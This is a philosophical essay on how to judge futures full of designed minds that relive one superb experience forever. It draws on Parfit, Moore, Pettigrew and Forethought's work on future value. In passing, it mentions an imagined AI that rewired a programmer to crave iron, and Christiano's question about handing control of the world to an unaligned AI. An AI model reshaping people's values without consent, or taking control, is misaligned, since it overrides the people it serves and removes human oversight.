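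Parfit favours global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life or a considerable part of one. You would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. Your morning cravings don't count separately, because you took them into account in forming those preferences. Parfit rejects the alternative of ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, because it would exclude too much. Someone in agony strongly wants it to stop and would rather not have that desire, yet the agony is obviously bad for him.

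The repeating future does well on a summative theory, because every replay satisfies another strong desire and so raises the total. The addict's case might therefore seem to discredit the inhabitants' contentment as well.

Parfit's global theory deals with the case of the addict, but it still favours the inhabitants of the repeating future. The summative result looks absurd because the addict's cravings conflict with his view of his life as a whole. The inhabitants have no such conflict. They want the next replay, prefer a life of replays to a varied one, and do not wish they had been made differently. They still have other human values that concern whole lives, such as wanting to have achieved something, and these could in principle count against endless replay. But the mind in Yudkowsky's essay chose its experience by consulting all its remaining values.

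Parfit's case would threaten this view only if the drug made its users glad to be addicts. Heathwood describes a similar case in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, on the condition that you never go back. He also offers a complacency pill that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. The new life may well be better if each life is judged by the desires you would have in it, but it looks dreadful judged by the desires you have now.

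Parfit had already argued against relying only on the desires a person actually has. Suppose you stay home to read *King Lear* and are glad you did not go to a party. If you had gone, you might have been glad of that instead. A theory that relied only on the preference you ended up with would imply that each evening was better than the other. Parfit therefore compares how strong your preference would be in each case. If you are very glad of the play but would have been only mildly glad of the party, the play gave you the better evening.

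This works for evenings, but it rewards anyone who can control how glad people are. Glover imagines a behaviour controller who proposes to turn him into Sisyphus Mark Three. Glover protests that his strongest desire is to remain a person who shapes himself, and the controller replies that he can make the later desire to roll stones even stronger. Glover has no obvious answer on a theory that weighs desires by strength alone. The builder of the repeating future could similarly make that future rank above any varied one by making its creatures love their replays more. The inhabitants' values would then set the standard, but the builder would have chosen those values in advance.

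### Counting only frustration

One way to stop the builder from making a future count as better by adding satisfied desires is to deny that new satisfied desires are worth anything. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, other things being equal. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. In an example that Dietz quotes, we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour.

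Peter Singer has compared such a view to a ledger in which creating a desire enters a debt and satisfying it only cancels the debt, so the best possible balance is zero. On this view, the scores from the worked example change completely, as the table shows. The table scores each future by its own inhabitants' values and counts every replay in full. The last row adds some ordinary disappointments worth 50 in all.

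| Future | Satisfied desires count as gains | Only frustration counts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating future | 10,000 | 0 |
| Varied future, nobody ever disappointed | 7,000 | 0 |
| Varied future with some disappointments | 6,950 | −50 |

On Fehige's view, the repeating future is equal in value to an empty universe, and no varied future can be better than either. A varied future could equal them only if everyone in it got everything they ever wanted. Any future that resembled human life would contain unsatisfied desires, so it would be worse than an empty universe and therefore worse than the repeating future. Yudkowsky's statement that the repeating future is worth almost nothing is very nearly correct on this view, but this doesn't help him, because the best future anyone could build is worth no more.

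Antifrustrationism implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person living it than never having existed. Dietz calls this implication radically pessimistic and reports that Fehige accepts it. Dietz also argues that the doctrine abandons the idea that made it attractive, that a person's good depends on what that person already wants. Instead, it counts frustration as bad whether or not anyone cares about avoiding it. The inhabitants of the repeating future could make the same objection. They think their lives are splendid and would deny that an empty universe is just as good, so a theory that ranks the two equally doesn't use their values as the standard.

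Dietz looks for a position between Fehige's and simple addition. Suppose someone hypnotizes a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis seems to do her no good, but once she wants the book, giving it to her does. A bystander who knows the hypnosis is coming but cannot stop it can also benefit her by ordering the book early. To reconcile these judgments, Dietz considers a rule under which people ignore a desire only if their present choice determines whether it will exist.

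Under this proposal, travellers who came across the repeating future should give its inhabitants' values full weight, and so would have good reason not to interrupt the replays, but a builder deciding whether to create the inhabitants should give those values none. Dietz thinks the proposal has serious drawbacks, because how well a person's life went would then depend on who was asking and when. It has a further drawback for the inhabitants' standpoint, because people choosing between futures today are in the builder's position, and the inhabitants' values would therefore have no weight in the decision they were supposed to guide.

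### Why no inhabitant can complain

Suppose that one inhabitant, by some accident, came to regret what he was and blamed the people who had chosen his future over a varied one. They could reply that he had lost nothing by their choice, because he would not have existed in the varied future. This is the non-identity problem, which Glover takes from Parfit. Large decisions change who meets whom, and so who is born. Many people's parents or grandparents would never have met without a world war, and if a country chose a different energy policy, most or all of its people might be different individuals within a few generations.

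The problem threatens what Glover calls person-affecting views, which hold that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone better or worse off than he would otherwise have been. If none of the repeating future's inhabitants would have existed in the varied one, none of them is worse off for living in the repeating future, and on such a view the choice wronged nobody.

This defence does not cover every version of the case. People edited during their lives would have existed without the editing, which overrode wishes they already had. A designed mind might also have been the same individual with one more taste, and it could then say that its designer had left something out.

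Where the defence does apply, it permits too much. A policy that will kill people two centuries from now may also be the reason those people exist. If an act could be wrong only by leaving particular people worse off, nobody could object on the victims' behalf, provided their lives had been worth living until they were killed. Glover, whose discussion follows Parfit's, concludes that anyone opposed to killing remote descendants will find purely person-affecting moralities inadequate. One outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person.

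The absence of a victim doesn't seem to vindicate the repeating future, but it doesn't condemn it either. To call one future worse when different people live in each, we need a way to compare how well the two groups fare. If we measure each group by its own values, the repeating future comes out ahead, because its inhabitants are better satisfied than the people who would have lived in the varied one. Only a measure that gives weight to variety regardless of what the inhabitants think of it would reverse this result, and the inhabitants' own values cannot provide one.

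### A future with nobody to ask

The future without experience can be judged by its inhabitants' values only if the goals of an agent that feels nothing count as values. Theories of well-being based on desire give some reason to count them. Heathwood points out that a desire is satisfied, in the sense these theories use, when what the person wanted happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger with a fatal disease, strongly want him to recover, and never learn that he did. Your desire is still satisfied. Parfit did not think that the stranger's recovery made your life better, but the example shows that the idea of a satisfied desire does not rule out an agent that feels nothing.

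If unfelt goals count, the agent is getting what it wants and its future is a great success. So is a universe that an unconscious paperclip maximizer has filled with paperclips. Few defenders of this view would accept that, and most would probably count only the desires of conscious beings. But then a future without experience has no inhabitants whose values could set the standard. Defenders might still give that future a score of zero and rank it below one full of contented people, but the ranking would not express the values of anyone living in the future without experience.

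## The view that a future's worth does not depend on who judges it

If a future's worth does not depend on who judges it, the inhabitants of the repeating future and the people who recoil from it today could all be wrong about its worth. They could still be wrong even if they came to agree.

In a famous illustration of this view, the English philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, would say that both worlds are worth nothing, and could also believe this is true whatever anyone thinks. Moore and this hedonist agree that opinion doesn't make things valuable, but they disagree about what does. People who accept standpoint-independent value disagree about the repeating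 future in the same way.

### Three theories, three omission cases

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that rival theories of well-being have similar practical implications today. The paper is part of *Better Futures*, a series from the research organization Forethought. Money, health and education usually help people according to all of these theories. Their implications differ more once a civilization can design its own members, as the builder of the repeating future does.

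According to hedonism, only how experiences feel matters. An objective list theory adds goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which benefit people whether or not they want them. Perfectionism here means a view Parfit defended, with some hesitation, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986). It gives special weight to the best things in life, such as the best creative work and the best relationships, and holds that losing one of them can make the world worse even if people gain on balance.

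| Omission case | Hedonism | Objective list | Perfectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating future | Close to the best possible, because every moment is superb | Poor, because nobody learns or achieves anything new | Poor if most kinds of best thing have gone, though one may survive |
| Feelings without real objects | Just as good, because a false feeling can be as pleasant as a true one | Poor, because there are no real discoveries or friendships | Poor, because the best relationships and creative work are only imagined |
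| Future without experience | Worth nothing, because nobody feels anything | Disputed, because there are real discoveries but nobody enjoys them | Very poor, because nobody appreciates beauty or loves anyone |

Objective list theories give weaker grounds for condemning the repeating future than they seem to. The replayed experience might include a real friendship and a real insight, so each play could contain several items on the list. A single mind would learn nothing the thousandth time that it didn't learn the first. But if a million minds each have the insight once, each gains some knowledge. A list theorist who wants to condemn that version too will probably have to put variety on the list.

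Hedonists and objective list theorists also each think the other would waste the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. Such a future could lose almost everything of value on an objective list theory. If only experience matters, a future full of striving, art and friendship could be the tragic one, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. Surveys about the experience machine may show how many people are hedonists, but if a future's worth does not depend on who judges it, hedonism could be true even if nobody believed it.

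### Whether repeats add anything

The hedonist's high score for the repeating future assumes that each replay adds more pleasure. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, examines part of this assumption by asking what happens when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. He calls the view that there are two experiences Duplication, and the view that there is only one Unification. If Unification were true, a trillion minds living through the same perfect moment would have one experience between them, and the hedonist would have to count it once. (If the inhabitants remember earlier plays, their states differ slightly each time, so the problem would not arise in the same form.)

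Bostrom argues for Duplication. Unification implies that copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain, so nobody could object to the copying as a source of pain. It would also be strange if torturing a person did less harm because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure.

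His other argument is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a wrong reading from any instrument. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, far more observers will read 2.7 than 3.1, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But if identical experiences counted as one, the two readings would be equally common among experiences, and this would no longer explain why we can trust our instruments.

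These arguments show at most that replays are additional experiences, not that they have additional value. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* argues that someone could accept that there are two identical streams of experience and still deny that two are worth twice as much as one.

In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a universe that begins, collapses and then happens again exactly as before. The second run might add no value, add as much as the first, add some but less than the first, or make the whole worse. In the earlier worked example, where a repeat keeps a fraction *d* of the first play's worth, these views correspond to *d* being zero, one, between zero and one, or below zero.

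To argue that the second run adds something, Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish with a thirty-second memory. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, meeting the same reeds and fish and enjoying them afresh each time. If we paused it and explained the situation, it would still want to see what was around the next bend. Ending its swim would deprive it of something good, however many circuits it had already made. Schwitzgebel allows that the first circuit might be special, so he favours the view that repeats add less than the original.

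This example compares swimming on with stopping. It doesn't tell us whether the goldfish would be better off in a river, which is closer to the choice between the repeating future and the varied one. The example gives no reason to put *d* as high as 0.7, where the repeating future overtakes the varied one, but it is hard to believe that the goldfish's next circuit is worth as little as Yudkowsky's claim requires.

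The philosopher Ben Bramble defends a form of hedonism in which purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a person's life. This view supports Yudkowsky's verdict, but *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that it faces a dilemma. If repeated pains still make a life worse, pleasure and pain affect well-being in implausibly different ways. If repeated pains don't count either, eternal pleasure could be no better for someone than eternal suffering. Under the second option, if two people had been through the same pleasures and pains once, and one then relived only the pleasures forever while the other relived only the pains, neither continuation would make any difference to how well the person's life went.

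Anyone who says that replayed bliss is worth nothing faces a similar problem, since hardly anyone would say that replayed torture doesn't matter. The critic could avoid this problem by treating variety as a separate good that the world has lost, rather than as a condition on the value of pleasure. A replay would then still have some value, and the critic would need another explanation of why the repeating future as a whole is so poor.

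### Wholes and their parts

Moore argues in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that we must not assume the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. His example is a person's awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness of something dull may also have very little value, but awareness of something beautiful is very valuable. Moore calls a whole of this kind organic.

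Suppose that the object alone is worth 1, bare awareness is worth 1, and the two together are worth 100. Removing either part leaves 1, a loss of 99 per cent rather than the half one would expect from the value of each part alone. A future could likewise lose most of its worth when a single element disappears, even if that element is worth little by itself.

Moore distinguishes a part of a valuable whole from a means to it. If the laws of nature were different, we might get the same good without the means, but we could never have the whole without its part. The distinction matters for boredom because variety could be either. A builder who has already found the best experience can do without variety if it is only a means to finding better ones, but not if it is part of what makes a life or a world good.

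The same idea can apply to a single life. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) says the simplest way to relate the value of a life to the value of its days is to add up the days. A life that repeated one superb day would then be superb, but on Moore's principle a life could be poor even if every day in it were excellent. A critic of the one-mind version needs something like Moore's principle, because there is nothing wrong with any particular day.

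But Moore's principle only makes this verdict possible. It doesn't establish that variety is one of the parts that matter so much, and someone could also use it to defend repetition, as when a refrain improves a song. His own example fits the future without experience best, because the missing part there is awareness. Moore's work also helps somewhat with feelings that have no real objects. He thought that true belief could add greatly to the value of loving or admiring something, even if the belief had little value on its own, and he ranked love of qualities a person really has above love of qualities the person only seems to have.

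*On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle and contrasts organic unities with mere sums of value. Someone who prefers sums could count variety as one more good. The repeating future would then lack only the value that variety adds. That might be enough to rank it below the varied future, but to call it nearly worthless, they would have to say that variety outweighs all the other goods combined.

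### Losing the best things in life

Parfit developed perfectionism to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with extremely good lives. One argument for this claim moves from the smaller population to the larger one in many steps. In some, the best-off people lose a little and an equally large group gains much more. Each of these steps looks like an improvement, but by the end the only good things left in life are muzak and potatoes.

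Parfit suggests refusing an early step. Perhaps Mozart's music is lost in one step, Haydn's in the next, then Venice, then Verona. A perfectionist can say that losing Mozart makes the world worse, even if the people affected gain on balance. Parfit supports this with a choice about his own future. He would rather have a hundred years of ecstasy than live forever on muzak and potatoes, though each day of that life would be worth living. He thinks no number of those days could be as good for him as the century of ecstasy.

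Parfit knew that perfectionism was open to attack. Music shades from Mozart down through Haydn to composers nearly as good as Haydn, so it is hard to see why no amount of slightly worse music could make up for losing the best. He admitted that the view seemed "at times, crazy", but he did not see how else to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

Whether the argument condemns the repeating future depends on what counts as a best thing. That future gives up nearly all of the best things in life for endless copies of one, which seems to count against it. But if perfectionists care about how good the single best episode is, they should prefer the repeating future, because its one episode is better than any in the varied future. Parfit sometimes seems to think this way. He says he would no longer regard a larger, worse-off population as worse if its people heard good music only a few times in their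 lives but that music was better than any in the smaller population.

If perfectionists care about preserving many different kinds of excellence, they should prefer the varied future. Mozart's music, a long marriage and a mathematical proof are excellent in different ways, so having the best of one doesn't replace the others. This seems the more natural reading of perfectionism, since perfectionists mourn the loss of Venice as well as the loss of Mozart. But it assumes that variety matters, so a defender of the repeating future who doesn't already think so has no reason to accept it.

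### How much a single flaw could cost

In a simple model in *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. In one example, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. If the low score is for diversity, the example closely resembles the repeating future, which does well in every respect but one.

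The model makes Yudkowsky's claim precise, but it supports the claim only if the factors multiply. If we averaged them instead, the same future would keep about three-quarters of its possible value. When Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the model to diversity, they say only that a future of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, could lose almost all its value if diversity is morally important.

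Forethought's essay measures value by comparing gambles. Extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. A future scores less than 0.5 if a 50-50 gamble between extinction and a best feasible future would be better than getting that future for certain. By this measure, even very pleasant futures score low on many theories. The essay considers a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people, with many cultures to choose from and very little suffering. For illustration, it assigns this future 0.0001 on a theory with no upper limit on value, and 0.8 on theories with a fairly low upper limit.

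On theories that set no upper limit on value, value grows roughly in proportion to the resources a civilization uses. A civilization confined to one galaxy would miss almost all achievable value, and so would one that used many galaxies less than optimally. Most of the achievable value can be just as hard to reach on some theories with a limit. If they score good and bad things separately, bad things in as little as one part in 10²² of a vast civilization could remove more than half of the achievable value. Small amounts of bad do less damage on theories that first subtract the bad from the good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think those theories have other serious problems.

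If value has no upper limit and each region of space adds to the total independently of the others, some arrangement of matter will yield the most value for the resources it uses, and the best future will contain as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long and varied history, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Even someone who cares about variety within each planet's history would then want to fill space with copies of one planet. To avoid this conclusion, critics of repetition must hold that the value of one region depends on what the others contain, which amounts to treating the whole universe as one of Moore's organic wholes.

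A participant in a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm removed might score just as low on this scale. The repeating future could therefore lack nearly all the value of a better one and still be wonderful by present standards, contrary to what Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" suggests.

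### Who is the better witness?

All these arguments rely on someone's judgment about a case. If value doesn't depend on standpoint, such judgments are only evidence of it, and the future's inhabitants may be better or worse placed to judge than we are. In *Utilitarianism*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed finding out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know and can fully appreciate both. If nearly all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the better pleasure. Mill thought that if a fool or a pig disagreed with Socrates, it was because they knew only their own side of the question.

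People today fail this test because nobody has lived through a perfect experience for the millionth time with no capacity for boredom. The inhabitants also fail it, because they know what variety is but have never enjoyed it for its own sake. Each group can therefore accuse the other of knowing only its own side.

An edited man who had once loved novelty would have experienced both conditions, as Glover's symmetry test requires, but he could now appreciate only one of them. Mill faced a similar difficulty with people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones as they get older. He replied that they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which is easily lost through neglect. A critic could say the same of the edited man, but he could answer that his old restlessness had kept him from appreciating repetition. Mill's test gives us no way to tell which of them is right.

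The philosopher L. A. Paul describes converts of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they tell you that life as a vampire is marvellous, that a mere human couldn't understand it, and that they would never go back. You have heard no vampire say otherwise, and you can't find out what it is like without becoming one yourself.

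Becoming a vampire changes what people care about. If it makes everyone approve of being a vampire, friends who have become vampires would be equally enthusiastic whether the life was better than yours or much worse, so their agreement shouldn't change your mind. The approval of the inhabitants of a future of endless replay has the same weakness, because their builder made minds that would approve of it. Our own approval of variety may be no better as evidence, because evolution would probably have given us a taste for novelty whether or not variety had any value of its own.

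The inhabitants can still reliably report how the replayed experience feels, which is all the evidence a hedonist needs. People who believe in other goods have a harder case to make, because nobody can feel whether variety matters apart from the enjoyment it brings. Hedonism is therefore easier to support with evidence than its rivals, though it may still be false.

### The anti-realist objection

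Moore was a realist about value. He thought there were truths about what is good, and that these were not facts of psychology or any other science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) places this non-naturalist realism close to the views of Sidgwick and other late nineteenth-century philosophers. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist. Mackie, who made the remark about Victorian genetic engineers, argued that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

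This objection is more pressing if neither we nor the inhabitants can tell whether variety matters in itself. An anti-realist will then ask what there is to be right or wrong about. We can describe everything that happens in the repeating future, including what its inhabitants feel and what we feel about them. It is hard to say what would be different if there were no further fact that their future was poor.

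A realist can reply that some truths can never be known. The number of dinosaurs that ever lived was either odd or even, though nobody will ever know which. But we understand what it would mean for that number to be odd, whereas the anti-realist says we don't understand what it would mean for variety to matter without mattering to anyone.

A better reply is that anti-realists also rely on reasons that don't depend on anyone's approval. Mackie offered his argument as a reason to stop believing in objective values, and presumably he thought it was a good reason whether or not his readers liked it. If there can be such reasons for belief, it is less strange that there should be such reasons to want a particular kind of future. An anti-realist may answer that reasons for belief are special because they help us reach the truth, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. Moore wavered late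 in life, after the American philosopher Charles Stevenson argued that calling something good expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact.

An anti-realist can still say that the repeating future would be poor even if everyone loved it, and mean this as an expression of a present attitude toward such futures. This is much like fixing the reference of "good" to present values. The future's inhabitants would be equally entitled to express the opposite attitude.

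The realist's case is most convincing for severe pain. It is hard to believe that agony is bad only because of someone's values, and anyone who has been in agony is qualified to judge. But nobody in the repeating future is in pain, and a person could be a realist about agony while doubting that repetition is bad independently of anyone's values.

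## Views that give both standpoints a say

People may have to choose between futures even if they can't tell whether present people or the inhabitants are right about the repeating future, or think there is no right answer. They might try to give both groups a say by averaging the two groups' scores, requiring both to approve, or deferring to the inhabitants only if the inhabitants' values came about in an acceptable way.

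### Averaging the scores

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, develops an averaging rule for one person whose values change. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he cared about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that he thinks of himself in such decisions as a collective of selves with different values. The present self chooses for all of them, as a chief executive acts for a company.

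In Pettigrew's main example, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and value the police job at 10. Pettigrew scores each job using only the values of the selves who would exist if she took it. The conservation job scores 5, because her values would stay the same, and the police job scores a weighted average of 3 and 10. If she ignores her past selves, she should join the police unless her present values get more than about 71 per cent of the weight.

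We can average the scores from the earlier worked example in a similar way, after scaling each group's scores in proportion so that its favourite future gets 1. People today who think repeats are worth nothing give the varied future 1 and the repeating future about 0.001, while the inhabitants give them 0.7 and 1. If present values have a share *w* of the weight, the varied future averages 0.7 + 0.3*w* and the repeating future about 1 − 0.999*w*. The varied future wins once *w* is more than about 23 per cent. This threshold is low because the inhabitants already give the varied future 0.7.

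Under Pettigrew's rule, present people score both futures, and each future's inhabitants score only their own. This calculation departs from that rule by letting the inhabitants of the repeating future score the varied one, in which they would never exist. The inhabitants of the varied future love novelty, so they would score it as present people do. The table shows what share of the weight present values need for the varied future to score higher.

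| Scale | Both groups score both futures | Pettigrew's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 30% | 30% |
| Each group's best future scores 1, the other in proportion | 23% | Any share above zero |
| Each group's better future scores 1, its worse future 0 | 50% | Any share above zero |

The choice of scale can therefore decide the result. If present values had 25 per cent of the weight, then in the first column the varied future would rank higher on one scale and the repeating future would rank higher on the other two.

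Pettigrew rejects the rule of scoring everyone's best outcome 1 and worst outcome 0. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrifying tortures. Each becomes his new worst outcome and scores 0, which raises the score of everything above it, including eating a lemon ice cream. The same thing happens with futures. With only two futures, present values need half of the weight. If we add an empty universe that neither group wants, it scores 0, the inhabitants' score for the varied future rises to 0.7, and present values need 23 per cent of the weight.

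Pettigrew prefers a scale based on a person's comparisons of her own values at different times. Aneri, for example, might judge that her liking for police work has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two such judgments are enough to put her old and new values on one scale. An edited inhabitant who remembered loving novelty could also make these judgments, but a mind designed from scratch could not, and neither can anyone alive today. So nobody can check that an episode worth 10 by our values is also worth 10 by the values of newly created minds.

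### Who gets how much weight

Setting the weights by headcount lets population size decide the outcome, even though it seems fair. About eight billion people are alive today. They would have less than 1 per cent of the weight if the future had a trillion inhabitants, and less than 23 per cent if it had more than about 27 billion. A builder could therefore outweigh present people by making more minds. In the one-mind version, the same method gives present people practically all the weight, although that future may be just as repetitive. The method also leaves out the people who would have lived in the varied future and would have agreed with us.

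Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, for example by shared memories or similar values. One of his characters, Fernando, can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should do so however strongly his older self will object, because the stronger the objection, the further the older self's values are from Fernando's present ones, and the less they count. This would also answer Glover's behaviour controller, who relied on making the later desire strong enough.

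The inhabitants share with us almost everything on a list of human values, but they score the repeating future at 10,000 and we score it at 10. Pettigrew measures how close their values are to ours by the scores people give to the possible results of the choice. By that measure the inhabitants are very distant from us and get little weight. They could fairly complain that this rule gives them less weight for disagreeing with us about the thing in dispute.

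His argument for averaging also depends on all the selves with a claim on the decision belonging to one person. An edited population might have a similar unity with its earlier selves. Present people and newly designed minds do not obviously form such a group, which makes it harder to justify letting one choose for both.

Averaging the two counts isn't much of a compromise, either. Every replay after the first changes the average by the same amount, so the average is highest when nearly all the episodes are of one kind. Many people would think a future with 500 varied episodes and 500 replays was a fair settlement. It would score 3,510 out of a possible 7,000 by the strict present count and 8,500 out of 10,000 by the inhabitants' count, but its average would not be the highest available.

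### Approval before and after

If both groups must approve, no weights are needed. An argument about government policy shows why approval afterwards is not enough by itself. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if those people would themselves judge the nudge acceptable. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses an objection from Sunstein and L. A. Paul that a nudge may lead to an experience that changes people's values. Like the converts in Paul's vampire example, they may then approve of the nudge only because of that change.

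In a starker case from Pettigrew's book, Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months removes that risk. Whichever child she has, she will love it and be glad she did not have the other. Pettigrew says she should wait. She will be equally glad either way, so her present preference for a healthy child decides the matter.

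In both the repeating future and the varied future, the people living there would be glad to do so. If only approval counts, not its strength, their approval favours neither future. Present people approve only of the varied future, so only that future passes both tests.

A test that requires approval from both present people and the future's inhabitants depends mostly on present people, because whoever builds the future can design its inhabitants to approve of it. The inhabitants' approval still rules out some futures, such as one in which creatures who can get bored relive the same experience endlessly. Otherwise, the test gives present people a veto, which Americans in 1800 could have used against the America of 2000.

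Sometimes a person would regret every option. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will regret not writing a book that would have met them. Pettigrew does not think such regrets are decisive. He imagines a choice between two pills. One comes with lemon sorbet and makes you love it, but love chocolate ice cream even more. The other comes with chocolate ice cream and makes you hate it, but hate sorbet slightly more. The first is the better choice, although after either pill you would rather have chocolate. Likewise, people in a future could have excellent lives and still wish for a different future.

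The two verdicts conflict in Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist who will inherit vast estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants who farm it and arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. Because he expects to lose his ideals, he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he asks her to. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks Anna should refuse.

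Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the other person from it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person, so he can't release Anna from a promise she made to somebody else. This may explain why she is still bound, but it does not give earlier values general authority over later ones. Suppose the young Pyotr had signed a document evicting the peasants, made Anna promise never to cancel it, and later become ashamed of it. Few people would want her to keep that promise. We probably side with the young socialist largely because we think he was right about the land.

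Present people could follow Pyotr's example by making it impossible for their descendants to remove the love of novelty. That would protect them against a careless builder, but it would also bind descendants who had found good reasons to stop caring about novelty.

### How the values changed

To tell these cases apart, we could ask how the new values came about. The same question arises in building AI that respects human values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unclear what an AI meant to satisfy a person's preferences should do once those preferences change. They argue that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable or explain how reasons shape them. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and more basic values. If so, we can ask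 whether a new preference came from reasons the person could recognize or from something that bypassed their reasoning.

Giang, one of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity, so he considers spending time with a friend who has the balance right. If his values change as a result, it will be because he wanted them to. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, will gradually become more conformist if she joins the police. She can foresee this and accept the job anyway, but it isn't why she wants the job. The programmer whom Yudkowsky's imaginary AI rewired to crave iron had no part in the change. Most people would respect Giang's new values, disregard the programmer's, and hesitate over Aneri's.

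By this test, an inhabitant has a weak claim to set the standard for his future if someone removed his love of novelty without his permission. People who gave it up through their own reasoning have a much stronger claim. But if both futures contain the same experiences, it is strange to call one splendid and the other worthless because of events long before.

How a change comes about seems more relevant to the practical question of who may decide than to what a future is worth. A law passed by fraud may be as wise as the same law passed honestly, but citizens have less reason to accept it.

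The standard is hard to apply to minds that never loved novelty, because their values did not change. One option is to accept their values because nobody overrode earlier ones, but a builder could then avoid every objection by replacing people with new minds instead of editing them. That would be strange, since replacing a population seems at least as serious as changing its tastes.

We could also look at the whole civilization, whose values changed when the builder replaced people who loved novelty with minds that did not, and ask whether the earlier people agreed to this for good reasons. This closes the loophole, but only because whether the new values count then depends on present people's reasons.

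Another option is to let the new minds' own reflection settle the matter. We could ask only that they be able to examine and revise their values. Demanding that they have chosen their first values seems unfair, since nobody does, including ordinary children. The inhabitants of the repeating future would pass this test, because they have kept nearly all the human standards for examining and revising values. They could reflect for a thousand years and still see no reason to want variety.

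### Successors who carry on what we value

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that our reasons to care about future generations come mainly from attachments we already have, not from a general principle of doing as much good as possible. We want the things we value to last, so we want humanity to continue and later people to flourish.

Scheffler draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would destroy a thing worth 5 to replace it with one worth 10. Cohen thought we should regret the loss and that we have some reason to prevent it. People who share this attitude could object to the repeating future even if they accepted the inhabitants' count of 10,000 against 7,000, because that future would end nearly all the music, science and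 friendship that they hoped would continue.

Scheffler describes well what many people would mourn. The inhabitants of this future share most of our values but carry on hardly any of the activities through which people now pursue them. His attitude also leaves room for new things, so it does not require our successors to live as we do and would be less hostile to the America of 2000 than a simple veto. But the British philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler mostly describes how future generations already matter to us and does not show that they should. Scheffler also wants our successors to flourish, and the inhabitants would say that they are flourishing.

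In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which successors people should be content with, even if those successors were not trying to do what humans want. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* describes his question as whether such an AI could be valuable by its own standards and even by ours. Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does try to do what humans want.

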